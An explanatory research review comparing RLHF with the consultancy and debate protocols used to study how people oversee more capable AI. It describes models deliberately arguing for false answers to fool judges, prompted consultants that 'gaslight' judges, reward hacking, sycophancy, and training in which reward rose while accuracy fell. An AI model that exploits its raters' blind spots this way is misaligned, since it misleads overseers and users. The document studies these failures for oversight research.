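# Reinforcement learning from human feedback as a form of single-advocate consultancy

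## How RLHF, consultancy and debate work

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. A person, called the rater, scores or compares responses, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict those judgements. The language model being trained, called the policy, then learns to write responses that the reward model scores highly. OpenAI trained ChatGPT this way, and leading developers still use RLHF as one of several training stages. Researchers studying how people can supervise AI systems that know more than they do have compared the rater to a judge who hears only one persuasive expert. They call this arrangement consultancy and contrast it with debate, where a second expert argues the other side.

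In December 2024 Google changed the rules for contractors who rate answers by its Gemini assistant. Contractors had been free to skip a task if they lacked the expertise for it. According to Techzine's *Google’s Gemini terms force contractors to review AI responses outside their area*, the new guidelines read "You should not skip prompts that require specialized domain knowledge." Contractors were to rate the parts they understood and add a note about the rest. Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers* gives the same account. A contractor with no medical background could therefore have to rate a confident answer about a rare disease without being able to tell whether it was right. Another Google rater, quoted in Futurism's *AI Grunt Work*, worked on material about chemotherapy for bladder cancer and pictured a newly diagnosed patient reading it. Google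 replied that such ratings help it measure its products and "do not directly impact our algorithms or models". If that is so, these raters' mistakes did not train a model, as they would in RLHF.

### From ratings to a trained policy

The standard RLHF recipe dates from InstructGPT, a model OpenAI built in 2022. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes the first step as fine-tuning a base model, which can only continue text, on roughly 10,000 examples of instructions with good replies. The fine-tuned model answers a question instead of continuing with more questions, and it is the starting model for the later steps.

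The starting model now writes two or more responses to each of many prompts, and a rater says which response is better. Some developers instead have raters score each response, say from 1 to 5, but training on comparisons is more common. Raters may also mark how strongly they prefer one response, on a scale of five or eight points, though developers often keep only which response they preferred. Lambert notes that the chosen response need not be correct, because the rater only judged it better than the alternative and both may have been wrong.

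Raters can read only a small fraction of what a policy writes during training, so developers fit a reward model to stand in for them. It is usually a copy of the starting model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number. The Bradley-Terry formula, a standard model of paired comparisons, links those numbers to the raters' choices:

P(y preferred to y′) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′))

Here x is the prompt, y and y′ are two responses to it, and r(x, y) is the reward that the reward model gives y. The sigmoid function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a probability. Only the gap between the two rewards matters. If the rewards are equal, raters should split evenly. If y's reward is higher by 1, they should prefer y about 73% of the time, and if it is higher by 3, about 95% of the time.

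To fit r, developers minimise −log σ(r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r)) over all recorded comparisons, where y_c is the response the rater chose and y_r is the one the rater rejected. If the reward model puts the chosen response 3 points ahead, the loss on that pair is about 0.05. If it puts the rejected response 3 points ahead, the loss is about 3.05, and training pushes the two scores towards the rater's order.

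None of this includes a term for truth. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) treats Bradley-Terry as one of a family of "random utility models", in which r estimates whatever makes the population of raters favour one response over another. Correctness affects r to the extent that raters notice and care about it.

In the last step the policy, which begins as a copy of the starting model, writes responses to fresh prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. The objective is:

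maximise over π: E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π(·|x) ‖ π_ref(·|x))

The policy is π, and π(y|x) is the probability that it writes response y to prompt x. E[r(x, y)] is the average reward over the training prompts and the policy's own responses to them. π_ref is a frozen copy of the starting model. The KL term (Kullback-Leibler divergence) measures how far the policy has drifted from π_ref, and is the average of log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x) over the policy's current responses. It is zero if nothing has changed and grows large when the policy often writes responses that the starting model would almost never have written. Developers set the number β by hand to control how heavily drift is penalized.

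If training could solve this problem perfectly, the result would have a simple form, which Shapira and colleagues use in their analysis (their β is the inverse of the one here):

π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · e^(r(x, y)/β)

The ideal policy reweights the starting model's possible responses by reward. Suppose the starting model is equally likely to write either of two responses, and one has a reward 2 points higher. The ideal policy writes the higher-reward response about 7 times as often as the other when β = 1, and about 55 times as often when β = 0.5.

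The KL penalty is there because the reward is only a proxy for response quality. If training optimises the reward too hard, the reward keeps rising while the responses get worse. Lambert's examples are a policy that learns to write long, confident-sounding responses that are no more helpful, and one that repeats rare tokens (words or pieces of words) because a quirk of the reward model favours them. Gaining reward by exploiting errors in the reward signal, instead of doing the task better, is called reward hacking. The KL penalty slows reward hacking but does not correct the errors in the signal.

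Even a reward model that predicted raters' judgments perfectly would reproduce their mistakes, so it would reward convincing errors. A convincing error is a wrong response that raters accept as right, such as a fluent paragraph on a rare disease that names the wrong drug.

Sycophancy means endorsing what the user believes or wants to hear, even when it is wrong. Shapira and colleagues define a narrower, measurable version. They use prompts that convey a false belief, either outright ("I believe climate change is a hoax") or through the framing of a question. A(x, y) is how strongly response y endorses the belief in prompt x, from 0 to 1, and a policy's sycophancy is the average of A over these prompts and the policy's responses. Errors from ignorance alone do not count, since a model can make them when the user has expressed no belief. Other researchers use the word more broadly to include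 excessive praise, or siding with the user where no fact is at stake.

### When a model or a program does the rating

In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), a language model replaces the human rater, and the rest of the procedure is unchanged. The term comes from Anthropic's work on constitutional AI, in which people write a list of principles and a model picks which of two responses better fits a given principle. Before the reinforcement learning, Anthropic also had the model criticise and revise its own responses using the principles, and used the revisions as training examples.

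Much of the appeal of AI feedback is its low cost. Lambert estimates that in 2026 a single comparison costs a dollar or more from a human and less than a cent from a model. His rule of thumb is that model data are less noisy than human data but more biased. For example, models tend to prefer their own responses to those of other models.

A bigger change is to use a reward that does not depend on anyone's opinion. For a mathematics problem, a program can extract the final answer and compare it with the known one. For code, it can run unit tests, which check the output on inputs where the right result is known. In the simplest version, the reward is 1 if the check succeeds and 0 if it fails, so training needs no reward model. This method, called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, is used to train the reasoning models that followed OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1. Persuasive writing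 cannot make code pass a unit test, but a policy can still exploit a badly written test.

Most requests to an assistant have no such check, so developers combine the methods. DeepSeek trained R1 largely on verifiable problems, then added a final stage that mixed these with reward models for general preferences. In an intermediate method, a model grades each response against a rubric, a list of criteria for that prompt. A program could almost check some criteria, such as whether there are exactly five items, while others are more subjective, such as whether the writing is engaging.

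### Consultancy and debate

Consultancy began as a control condition in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), which tested whether giving the consultant an opponent helps the judge. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues designed the version without an opponent as a worst case of RLHF. The judge gets a question about a short story they never get to read, with two possible answers, one of them correct. The consultant has read the story and argues for a randomly assigned answer, which is correct half the time. The judge knows these odds but not whether the assigned answer is correct.

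The judge and consultant then take turns sending written messages. The judge can ask questions, challenge weak points and request evidence. The consultant can write up to 1,500 characters a turn, including up to 500 quoted from the story. The software certifies that the quotations are verbatim, so the consultant can choose misleading ones but cannot invent them. After each exchange, the judge assigns a probability to each answer and decides whether to continue.

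The judge's score is log₂(p) − 0.05t, where p is the probability the judge finally gave to the correct answer and t is the number of times the judge chose to continue. A judge who stops immediately and reports 50% scores −1. Reaching 90% on the right answer after two extra rounds scores about −0.25, while ending at 90% on the wrong answer scores below −3. Judges score best on average by reporting what they believe, and the small penalty per round discourages them from prolonging the session until they have seen most of the story.

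Debate is the older idea. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed it as a way to train AI systems on questions that people cannot judge unaided. Two agents see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, and a human judge reads the exchange and decides who won. The game is zero-sum. A suggested instruction to the judge is "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." The verdict is also the training signal. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) describes a judge who approves an answer as "allocating reward" to the system that gave it.

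Irving and colleagues illustrate this with a debate about where the judge should go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so Bob is ahead until Alice points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time. Bob answers that the expedited service takes only two weeks. At each step, an agent with a motive to do so tells the judge something they would not have thought of. The debate stays short enough to judge because the agents follow only the line of argument they think will decide the question, rather than listing every consideration for and against each place.

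Let H(q, x) be the judge's yes or no after reading statement x about question q. An agent on its own needs only some statement that gets a yes, written ∃x H(q, x). In a two-turn debate, it needs a statement that still gets a yes whatever reply y the opponent gives, written ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y). Whether this favours the truth depends on whether "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which Irving and colleagues call their central claim. They treat it as an empirical claim that may hold in some settings and fail in others.

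Michael and colleagues changed the game for their experiment. Each debater is assigned an answer, and one of the two answers is always false. Both write their opening statements without seeing the other's, then reply in turn. Each has 750 characters per round, so that the judge reads as much per round as in consultancy. A debater's score is log₂ of the probability that the judge finally gives to that debater's answer. The game is not strictly zero-sum, because the two scores do not add up to a constant, but raising one always lowers the other.

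### The hidden story

The stories come from QuALITY, a reading-comprehension dataset used in many of these experiments. Pang, Parrish and colleagues (2021), in *QuALITY*, collected texts averaging about 5,000 tokens, most of them science fiction from Project Gutenberg, and hired writers to read each one in full and compose questions with four options. One of the easier questions asks for a character's greatest fear: being disappointed, losing his mind, being lost and alone, or living forever. (It is being lost and alone.)

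To find the harder questions, they gave each one to five people who had 40 seconds to skim or search the text and 5 more to answer. Other people read the whole text with no time limit, and their answers determined which option was correct and whether the question was fair. The questions that most of the hurried readers got wrong form a subset named HARD, which holds 3,360 of the 6,737 questions. Michael and colleagues used only HARD questions that need more than a sentence or two of context, and cut the four options to the correct one and the most tempting wrong one.

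An experiment on oversight needs a judge who cannot work out the answer and an experimenter who already knows it. Real expert questions make both requirements hard to meet, because a judge may know a little medicine, and there is no answer key where experts disagree. Using an invented story mostly avoids both problems. General knowledge does not help a judge determine what a fictional character fears, and in 91% of the debates that Michael and colleagues ran, the judge's opening probability was between 45% and 55%. The debaters or the consultant have read the whole story, while the judge sees at most about 1.8% of an average story per round.

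This expertise is narrow, though. The expert has read a story that the judge has not, but does not necessarily reason any better, and the judge could catch up by reading for about half an hour. A contractor assessing an answer about a rare disease could not catch up that way. Anyone can also understand the evidence in a story once it is quoted, which is often untrue of a scan or a proof. When the judge is a language model, withholding the story may not work, because the Gutenberg texts are public and may have been in the model's training data.

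## How a rater's position compares with a consultancy judge's

Michael and colleagues describe consultancy as a "worst-case variant" of RLHF. In both, a non-expert evaluates one expert's answers and cannot assume those answers are correct. In consultancy, experimenters can count how often the non-expert believes a false answer.

Later researchers kept the comparison but worded it differently. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) ran consultancy and debate with language models in every role. They also treat consultancy as a worst case in which the feedback cannot separate correct from incorrect answers. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) use the worst-case phrase too, but also call their consultancy a "simplified version" of the oversight in RLHF.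 In the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael calls consultancy "the stand in for RLHF".

These claims have different implications for RLHF. If consultancy is a worst case, judges' ability to cope with it is good news for RLHF, but we can infer little about ordinary training from their failures. If it is a simplified version of RLHF or a stand-in for it, both the successes and the failures should carry over. Choosing between these readings requires checking how closely the parts of consultancy correspond to those of RLHF.

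### What corresponds to what

The consultant corresponds to the policy, the judge to the rater, and the judge's verdict to the rating. Both the consultant and the policy may know things that the person judging them does not, and both benefit from convincing that person. In the experiment by Michael and colleagues, people and GPT-4 played the consultant and the verdict trained neither, so it resembled a reward only loosely. Arnesen and colleagues did train their consultant, a version of the small open model Llama 3 8B, to raise the judge's confidence in whichever side it was defending. Their judge was another language model, a fine-tuned GPT-4 Turbo, which makes the arrangement close to RLAIF.

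The main similarity between consultancy and basic RLHF is that nobody in either has the job of finding flaws in what the expert wrote. Most of the other details differ.

### Who picks the answer

A consultant must argue for the answer it is assigned, but a policy gives whatever answer its training has made likely, and on many questions that answer is right. Michael and colleagues acknowledge that an RLHF model may be right more than half the time. Kenton and colleagues measured how often, using the consultancies in which the assigned answer matched the one the consultant model gave when asked directly. Those answers were correct on 88% of questions about an article hidden from the judge, 84% of text questions with no article, and 71% of questions that included images.

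Roger's *Open consultancy* (2024) proposes letting the consultant choose which answer to argue for, and argues that the result is "almost regular instruction-tuning RLHF". In a reply, a researcher from the team behind the original experiments defended assigning the answer by coin flip. If an RLHF model gives the right answer 90% of the time, a judge can score 90% by agreeing with everything, which makes it hard to see what any method of supervision adds. If the judge starts from 50/50, their accuracy reflects whatever they learn from the session. But the researcher would not want to use consultancy with a 50/50 split to answer real questions.

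So the coin flip drags down the judge's accuracy without making any particular false answer more convincing. It may even make the judge harder to fool. A judge who knows that half the answers are false has good reason to be suspicious, while a rater whose assistant is usually right will probably defer to it more. Michael and colleagues also showed their judges the correct answer after every session, so that they could learn from their mistakes. A contractor rating an answer about a rare disease may never find out whether it was right. Raters therefore see a smaller share of false answers than consultancy judges do, but they could easily accept a larger share of the ones they see. (The judges in Kenton and colleagues' experiment did accept more of the false answers that consultants had picked for themselves, though those were probably harder questions.)

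Michael and colleagues think the main difference is that a consultant with the false answer is explicitly trying to mislead. Nobody instructs a policy to do that. Early in training, a policy's errors are mostly plain mistakes, so consultancy exaggerates the danger at that stage. But RLHF makes high-scoring responses more common whatever the reason for their score, so it can produce misleading responses without anyone or anything intending them. The difference in intent should therefore matter less the longer a policy is trained against a fallible rater.

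The experiments also may not have tested the worst case. Kenton and colleagues point out that their consultant models had been trained with RLHF, partly for honesty, which may have made them poor liars. Michael and colleagues suspected that GPT-4 was not yet as good at deception as a person.

### What the rater can ask and see

A consultancy judge can cross-examine the consultant, whereas a rater normally reads a finished response and rates it. The crowdworkers in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) were an exception. They chatted with the assistant over several turns and chose the better of two responses each time, so they could ask it to explain itself and then rate the explanation.

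There is little evidence so far that raters are worse off without questions, though one would expect questions to help. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tried judge questions in preliminary runs, found no significant effect on accuracy, and dropped them. Kenton and colleagues left questions out of their debates because an earlier study had found no benefit with either human or model judges. Arnesen and colleagues left them out of consultancy.

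Raters also see less argument in favor of an answer than consultancy judges do. Elasky and colleagues order their protocols as a series of possible reward signals. In the protocol closest to a language model acting as a bare reward model, the judge sees only the problem and the proposed answer. Full consultancy adds two rounds in which the model defends that answer, and this made their judges agree with the model more often, whether it was right or wrong. In this respect the consultancy judge has the harder job, unless the response is itself persuasive, as a long and confident answer to a medical question might be.

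The judge in the story experiments cannot read the story, while a rater often has the document that the policy summarised, or can run the code it wrote. Where raters can check the policy's work, the comparison with consultancy makes their task look harder than it is. But a rater may be unable to follow the source. Some of the later experiments are closer to this situation, because the judge sees the whole problem but is worse at solving it. In one of Elasky and colleagues' pairings, on a set of abstract grid puzzles called ARC-AGI-2, the debating model could solve 62.5% of the puzzles alone and the judge 12.5%. It also matters whether the reward model sees the source.

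Many raters see two responses at once. For Meta's *Llama 2* (2023), annotators wrote a prompt, chose between two sampled responses, and marked their choice as significantly better, better, slightly better, or negligibly better (which also covered "unsure"). In format, this is closer to double consultancy than to single consultancy. A second response may expose an error the rater would otherwise miss, but only if the two responses differ on that point.

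Some feedback is on a single response rather than a pair, though. In an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, OpenAI added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that ChatGPT users give to responses (*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, OpenAI, 2025). These users judge a response with no rival beside it, and can ask follow-up questions first. This is about as close to consultancy as real training data gets. However, user ratings were only one of several reward signals, and others addressed such things as correctness.

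### The reward model in between

A consultant has to convince the judge directly, whereas a policy trained with RLHF has to raise the reward model's score.

Both of Roger's reservations about equating open consultancy with RLHF concern the reward model, which usually responds to more than how convincing an answer is. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 8* lists helpfulness, honesty, harmlessness, tone, format, length and taste among the things the reward model combines into one number, along with the annotators' psychology and the interface they used. A policy can therefore gain reward by improving an answer's formatting without making the answer more convincing.

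The other reservation is that a reward model, being a language model, may have memorised facts that the rater never knew. This could make RLHF safer than consultancy on well-documented questions, but only to the extent that raters tend to prefer true answers. The reward model can't have memorised answers to unsettled questions, which are the ones that research on supervising advanced AI is ultimately about.

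However, a reward model can give high scores to responses that would not fool a person. It is trained on responses that raters saw, and the policy's responses become less like those as the policy changes. *Llama 2* warns that the reward model's accuracy can then degrade quickly, so the developers collected comparisons every week and gathered new ones on the latest model before each round of training. A consultancy with a human judge has no equivalent of this failure. "Worst case" is therefore not strictly accurate, because consultancy is harsher than RLHF about who picks the answer and about intent but leaves out this source of error.

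### Propaganda as a closer model of RLHF

Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) tried to model RLHF more directly in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*. In their protocol, Propaganda, an agent writes a single argument for one answer and the judge reports how probable that answer is. They treat this probability as the human rating. The judge asks the agent no questions, which is closer to most raters' position than consultancy with cross-examination. But Propaganda still has no reward model and no pair of responses to compare.

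Sudhir and colleagues also changed what to measure. Earlier experiments had measured how often the judge was right, but a judge can score well on that measure without overseeing the agent at all. To show this, they imagine a protocol called OpenTrust, where the agent picks its answer and the judge always believes it. On a sample of school mathematics problems, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose to argue for the correct answer more than 90% of the time, so a judge following OpenTrust would also be right more than 90% of the time.

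Their replacement, the agent score difference, measures how much better an agent does by arguing for the truth:

agent score difference = log p_T − log p_F

p_T is the probability that the judge gives the true answer after hearing an agent argue for it, and p_F is the probability that the judge gives the false answer after hearing an agent argue for it. These come from two separate runs, so a judge can find both arguments convincing, and the probabilities need not add up to 1. Akbir Khan, another debate researcher, wrote in a reply to Roger that he could make a plausible argument that √3 is rational and another that it is irrational, and a consultancy judge might accept either one. A debate judge would see both arguments and could pick only one. In a debate between identical debaters who speak simultaneously, the transcript is the same whichever debater one is scoring, so p_F = 1 − p_T and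 the agent score difference carries the same information as the judge's own score.

The metric uses both runs, so it needs no assumption about how often an agent would lie and avoids the coin-flip problem. It also allows a comparison with a judge who hears no argument. An agent rewarded for agreeing with that judge's existing opinion does best by saying what the judge already thinks, which Sudhir and colleagues liken to supervised learning.

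The experiment used 100 questions from GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, with plausible wrong answers written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The agents were Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Haiku, each with and without a calculator, and DeepSeek-V3 without one. The judge, GPT-4o mini, was a weaker model and never had a calculator. Consultancy and debate each had four versions, which differed in the number of turns and who spoke when.

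| Protocol | Agent score difference | Judge's score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Judge with no help | 1.235 | −0.238 |
| Propaganda | 1.229 | −0.341 |
| Consultancy (four versions) | 0.283 to 0.367 | −0.629 to −0.545 |
| Debate (four versions) | 1.366 to 1.423 | −0.158 to −0.142 |

These figures use squared error (the Brier score) instead of logarithms, because a logarithm goes to minus infinity if the judge reports a probability of zero. On this scale the agent score difference can reach 2, and 0 means that true and false arguments earn the same. For a judge with no help, the difference equals 4p − 2, where p is the average probability given to the correct answer, so the unaided judge's 1.235 corresponds to about 81%. The same formula applies to simultaneous debate, whose best result of 1.423 corresponds to about 86%, only about five percentage points higher than the unaided judge.

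Under propaganda, where the judge reads a single argument, truth's advantage, and so the agent's incentive to argue for it, was almost exactly the same as with the judge's unaided opinion. But the judge was less accurate, with a clearly worse score (0 is perfect). That score averages over true and false arguments, assuming that the agent favours whichever earns more reward but still sometimes argues for the other.

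Consultancy did far worse than either. Sudhir and colleagues conclude that the back-and-forth lets the consultant "gaslight" the judge. If so, raters benefit from not asking questions, and consultancy results make RLHF look worse than it is.

Some of the gap between 1.229 and 0.3 could also come from the agents' prompts, which differed between the two protocols. The consultant's prompt said that it did not matter whether its answer or its arguments were correct, and that its "sole goal" was to convince the judge. Propaganda used the debaters' prompt, which also asked for the strongest possible case but told the agent to look for a plausible interpretation of the question that would make its answer right. That prompt also mentioned an opponent, though Propaganda had none. Separating the effect of the wording from that of the protocol would require running both protocols with the same prompt.

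Sudhir and colleagues call their test "small and demonstrative". It used one judge model and one kind of question. The judge already assigned 81% probability to the right answer, so its position is not much like that of a contractor who knows nothing about a disease. The agents lied because they were prompted to, so the results depend on how well models imitate a dishonest agent.

Sudhir and colleagues also checked whether the advantage for truth grows as agents become more persuasive. It did for Propaganda, which would be encouraging for RLHF, but the trend is based on only five agent set-ups. They also measured persuasiveness by assuming that an agent will more often argue for the answer that gives it a higher score, so the measure is partly derived from the agent score difference.

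### Why judge accuracy is not the training incentive

In an example from Sudhir and colleagues, a judge gives a truthful agent's answer a probability of 0.8 and a lying agent's answer 0.6. Both are above one half, so the judge accepts both. If the agent lies half the time, the judge is right half the time, which is no better than chance. But the truthful agent's score is log 0.8 ≈ −0.22 and the liar's is log 0.6 ≈ −0.51, so telling the truth scores 0.29 higher.

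RLHF can greatly amplify a small gap like that. If the reward r in the formula for the ideal policy is the log of the judge's probability, and the starting model is equally likely to give the true answer or the false one, training multiplies the odds of the true answer by (0.8/0.6)^(1/β). With β = 1, the policy gives the true answer only 1.33 times as often as the false one. With β = 0.1, it does so about 18 times as often, or roughly 95% of the time, even though the judge accepts every lie.

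Training rewards falsehood if the false responses that the policy can produce outscore the true ones, and poor judge accuracy alone does not show that they do. Roger similarly argues that in open consultancy, an expert trained to be convincing will end up choosing the truth if it is easier to argue for, even if the expert has bad intentions.

One of Roger's toy models extends this to a case where true answers are only slightly more convincing on average and the judge's reactions are very noisy. A judge who sees the two arguments side by side will pick the right one only about half the time, but an expert that cannot predict the noise still does best by always arguing for the truth. Roger admits that these assumptions are somewhat unrealistic, and the one about prediction seems the most doubtful for RLHF. If raters repeatedly make the same mistake, such as trusting answers with citations,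 a policy can learn to exploit it. Khan also rejects the model's starting point, because he sees no reason to assume that true answers are more convincing when a non-expert hears only one side.

A high accuracy can mislead in the other direction. A judge might give every true answer 0.7 and give the false answer 0.2 on nine questions out of ten, but on the tenth find the false answer so plausible that it gets 0.9. With sides assigned by coin flip, this judge is right 95% of the time. On the tenth question, however, the policy gets more reward for the false answer, and with β = 0.1 it will end up giving that answer about 12 times as often as the true one. The agent score difference for this judge is still comfortably positive because it is averaged over all the questions. Sudhir and colleagues suggest that future work should look at the worst cases too.

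When a question is too hard for the policy, all of its responses may be wrong, and training then favors the most convincing one. Elasky and colleagues argue that accepting wrong answers does more harm in training than rejecting right ones, because accepting a wrong answer reinforces flawed reasoning, while rejecting a right one only withholds a reward. That seems right as a rule of thumb, but it understates the harm of rejecting right answers. Training responds to differences in reward, so marking down a true answer also helps any false answer that competes with it.

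Most consultancy experiments do not measure any of this directly, because they do not train any models. Kenton and colleagues say they care about the behaviour that training would eventually produce, and that prompting models to play the roles gives little evidence about it. Michael makes a similar point in a talk, noting that the debate experiments had raised the accuracy of supervisors, but the goal is to train more accurate models. In at least one study that did train a model, the reward kept rising while the share of correct answers fell. That study, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), trained a Gemini model on mathematics problems with a weaker Gemini model as the only judge.

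## How judges fare with a single advocate

Michael and colleagues ran their experiment at New York University in 2023 with 19 participants, 12 of them undergraduates from the university's debate team. People judged all 413 sessions, and the experts were either other participants or GPT-4. When people argued, judges picked the right answer in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies. When GPT-4 argued, they were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies, a difference that could easily be chance. Some of the questions were ambiguous, so the highest achievable accuracy was probably about 92.5%.

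The 74% combines very different results for false and true answers. When a human consultant defended the false answer, judges accepted it 40% of the time (the false positive rate). If half the consultants were telling the truth, judges must have accepted about 88% of the true answers. With GPT-4 as the consultant, the false positive rate was only 13%, but judges also rejected 26% of the true answers. Michael and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 lied so badly that judges often caught it, but that judges had no equally decisive evidence when it was telling the truth.

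Dishonest human consultants mostly succeeded by leaving things out. In 52% of the wrong verdicts (about 13 out of 25), the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of the consultant. Yet consultants quoted about 400 characters of new text per round, slightly more than two debaters did between them, and by the end judges had seen 5.8% of the story, compared with 3.5% in debate. Judges who have not read the story do not know which passage to ask for, though careful questioning sometimes drew out the key evidence.

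Judges were also too confident after consultancy. Their average score was −1.24, compared with −0.89 in debate, and stopping immediately and reporting 50% would have scored −1. Some of consultancy's lower score comes from the penalty for long sessions, since consultancies averaged four rounds and debates 2.7.

There are reasons to be cautious about the ten-point gap between debate and consultancy. Michael and colleagues only added consultancy in June, four months after they started collecting debates, and the mix of participants changed in the meantime. The p-value of 0.04 also assumes that sessions were independent, though many shared a story. The researchers used partial controls to check for some of these problems.

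They also conclude that consultancy gets worse as the expert gets better, since judges were 80% accurate when the expert was GPT-4 and 74% accurate when it was a person, but that difference is not significant. The false positive rate rose much more strikingly, from 13% to 40%, though each figure comes from only 40 or 50 sessions.

### More persuasive consultants

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) varied the consultant's skill. (This is the same Khan who disputed Roger's toy model.) They used the same kind of hidden story, with language models as the experts and both people and models as judges. Over three rounds, a consultant could write 300 words a round and each debater 150, so judges read the same amount either way.

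The main test with people had 21 judges, 47 questions and 953 verdicts. Judges were right 78% of the time in consultancy and 88% in debate. Other judges, who were given a separate batch of questions and saw only each question and its two answers, were right 60% of the time. Model judges were right 54% of the time in consultancy, 76% in debate and 48% when they saw only the question and answers. Accuracy with a single advocate was therefore 18 points higher than with none for people, but only 6 points higher for models.

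To make a consultant more persuasive, Khan and colleagues had it write several versions of each argument. A second model, which had no access to the story, then picked the version it predicted the judge would find most convincing. This method, called best-of-N sampling (N is the number of versions), resembles a weak form of RLHF because a stand-in for the judge selects the argument without checking whether it is true.

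As N grew, consultants on both sides won over the model judge more often, but the ones with the false answer improved faster, and the judge's accuracy fell. The connection is simple arithmetic. Let a_T be the share of true answers that the judge accepts and a_F the false positive rate. With half the consultants on each side,

accuracy = ½·a_T + ½·(1 − a_F) = ½ + ½·(a_T − a_F)

Accuracy therefore falls whenever a_F rises by more than a_T. A consultant who always won, whichever answer it argued for, would reduce accuracy to 50%. Khan and colleagues add this point when they draw their trend lines, so the far end of those lines is not a measurement. In debate, only one side can win, and accuracy rose with the debaters' skill.

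Khan and colleagues suggest that the liars improved faster because the RLHF-trained models already argued well for true answers but badly for false ones, which left the false side more room to improve. If that is right, the decline partly reflects the models' starting point, and a model with no training in honesty might show a smaller decline but would start with a higher false positive rate.

*Open consultancy* offers a more hopeful reading of the same data. Even after heavy selection, the judge accepted true answers more often than false ones, and Roger expects that the gap would grow if measured in log-odds, which he considers the natural scale for a reward. In an invented example, selection raises a_T from 80% to 95% and a_F from 50% to 75%. The judge now accepts more false answers, and accuracy drops from 65% to 60%. But the odds of acceptance were 4 times as high for a true answer as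 for a false one, and now they are 6.3 times as high, so the extra reward for a true answer has gone up on a log-odds scale. If the reward is the logarithm of the probability instead, the extra reward has gone down, from 0.47 to 0.24.

Some evidence suggests that a consultant's skill matters with human judges too. When Khan and colleagues gave people weaker consultants, built on Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5, these consultants were clearly less persuasive than GPT-4-Turbo, and judges' accuracy depended less on whether the consultant was arguing for the correct answer. However, these sessions used a different batch of questions.

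They also found that taking a majority vote over several verdicts by the same model judge raised its accuracy in debate by 4 points but lowered it slightly in consultancy. Voting cancels out random errors, so the judge's errors in consultancy were apparently systematic, with the same argument fooling it repeatedly. Pooling several people's verdicts did help in consultancy, which suggests that different arguments fool different people. A reward model trained on judgments from a varied group of raters might therefore average out some of their mistakes, though not the ones most of them share.

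The human judges' mistakes look much like those at New York University. Khan and colleagues read every session that ended in a wrong verdict. In 74% of the consultancies among these, the judge failed to extract key evidence from a consultant arguing for the false answer. In 14%, the judge accepted the consultant's answer without any plausible evidence.

Verified quotations helped judges most. In experiments by Khan and colleagues, model judges became more accurate when consultants and debaters could present only verified quotes, and less accurate when they could present only arguments. The consultant in these experiments has to reveal parts of the real story, which a dishonest consultant would rather withhold. A rater reading a confident answer about a rare disease usually gets the argument without verified quotes.

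### Judges who already know something

In the story experiments, judges start out knowing almost nothing, so nearly anything they learn is a gain. A single advocate looks considerably less useful for raters, who usually know a little about the subject or think they do.

Kenton and colleagues tested judges on nine sets of questions, with 128 questions from each. Three of the sets came with an article that the judge could not see. In the others, on subjects such as mathematics, logic and graduate-level science, the judge saw everything the consultant saw but was usually a weaker model. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote the arguments, and four models served as judges. Judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy across these tasks.

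Debate and consultancy both look less effective when compared with a judge working alone. Where there was no hidden article, debate gave judges little or no advantage over answering the question themselves. On questions with images, the judge was significantly less accurate with consultancy than alone. That judge was Gemini 1.5 Pro, the same model as the consultant, and it had the same information. Consultancy also made the judge perform worse in the small test by Sudhir and colleagues.

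In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested people on real subjects they might have mistaken beliefs about. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, each with one true and one false, about ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, such as mirror life and supersonic aircraft. Someone who believes that supersonic aircraft never existed will probably give the wrong answer to a question about 1970s aviation policy. About half the judges in each condition started with the wrong general belief. Claude Opus 4.5 played the consultant and both debaters.

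In the experiment, people made 507 decisions across consultancy and four versions of debate, some of which added group discussion. In the basic version of debate, each judge chose a statement, read one debate and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Accuracy in consultancy barely changed, going from 51.25% to 48.75%.

However, the debate group started below chance and lower than the other group, so it had more room to improve. With roughly a hundred people per condition, the nine-point difference in final accuracy could easily be luck. The improvement within the debate group is better supported (p = 0.028 after correction for multiple tests).

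If average accuracy doesn't change after consultancy, people may have ignored the consultant, or it may have swayed them equally well towards true and false statements. The difference matters for training, because a policy gains nothing by trying to persuade a rater who ignores it. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) hints at which is more likely. Its judges assessed claims about COVID-19, and their accuracy went from 61.4% to 60.0% after consultancy and from 63.2% to 70.1% after debate. Consultancy tended to make them more confident whether or not they were right. When the consultant agreed with them, they often became surer of what they already thought, and when it disagreed, they frequently resisted. This suggests that the consultant did influence the judges, though it didn't easily change their minds.

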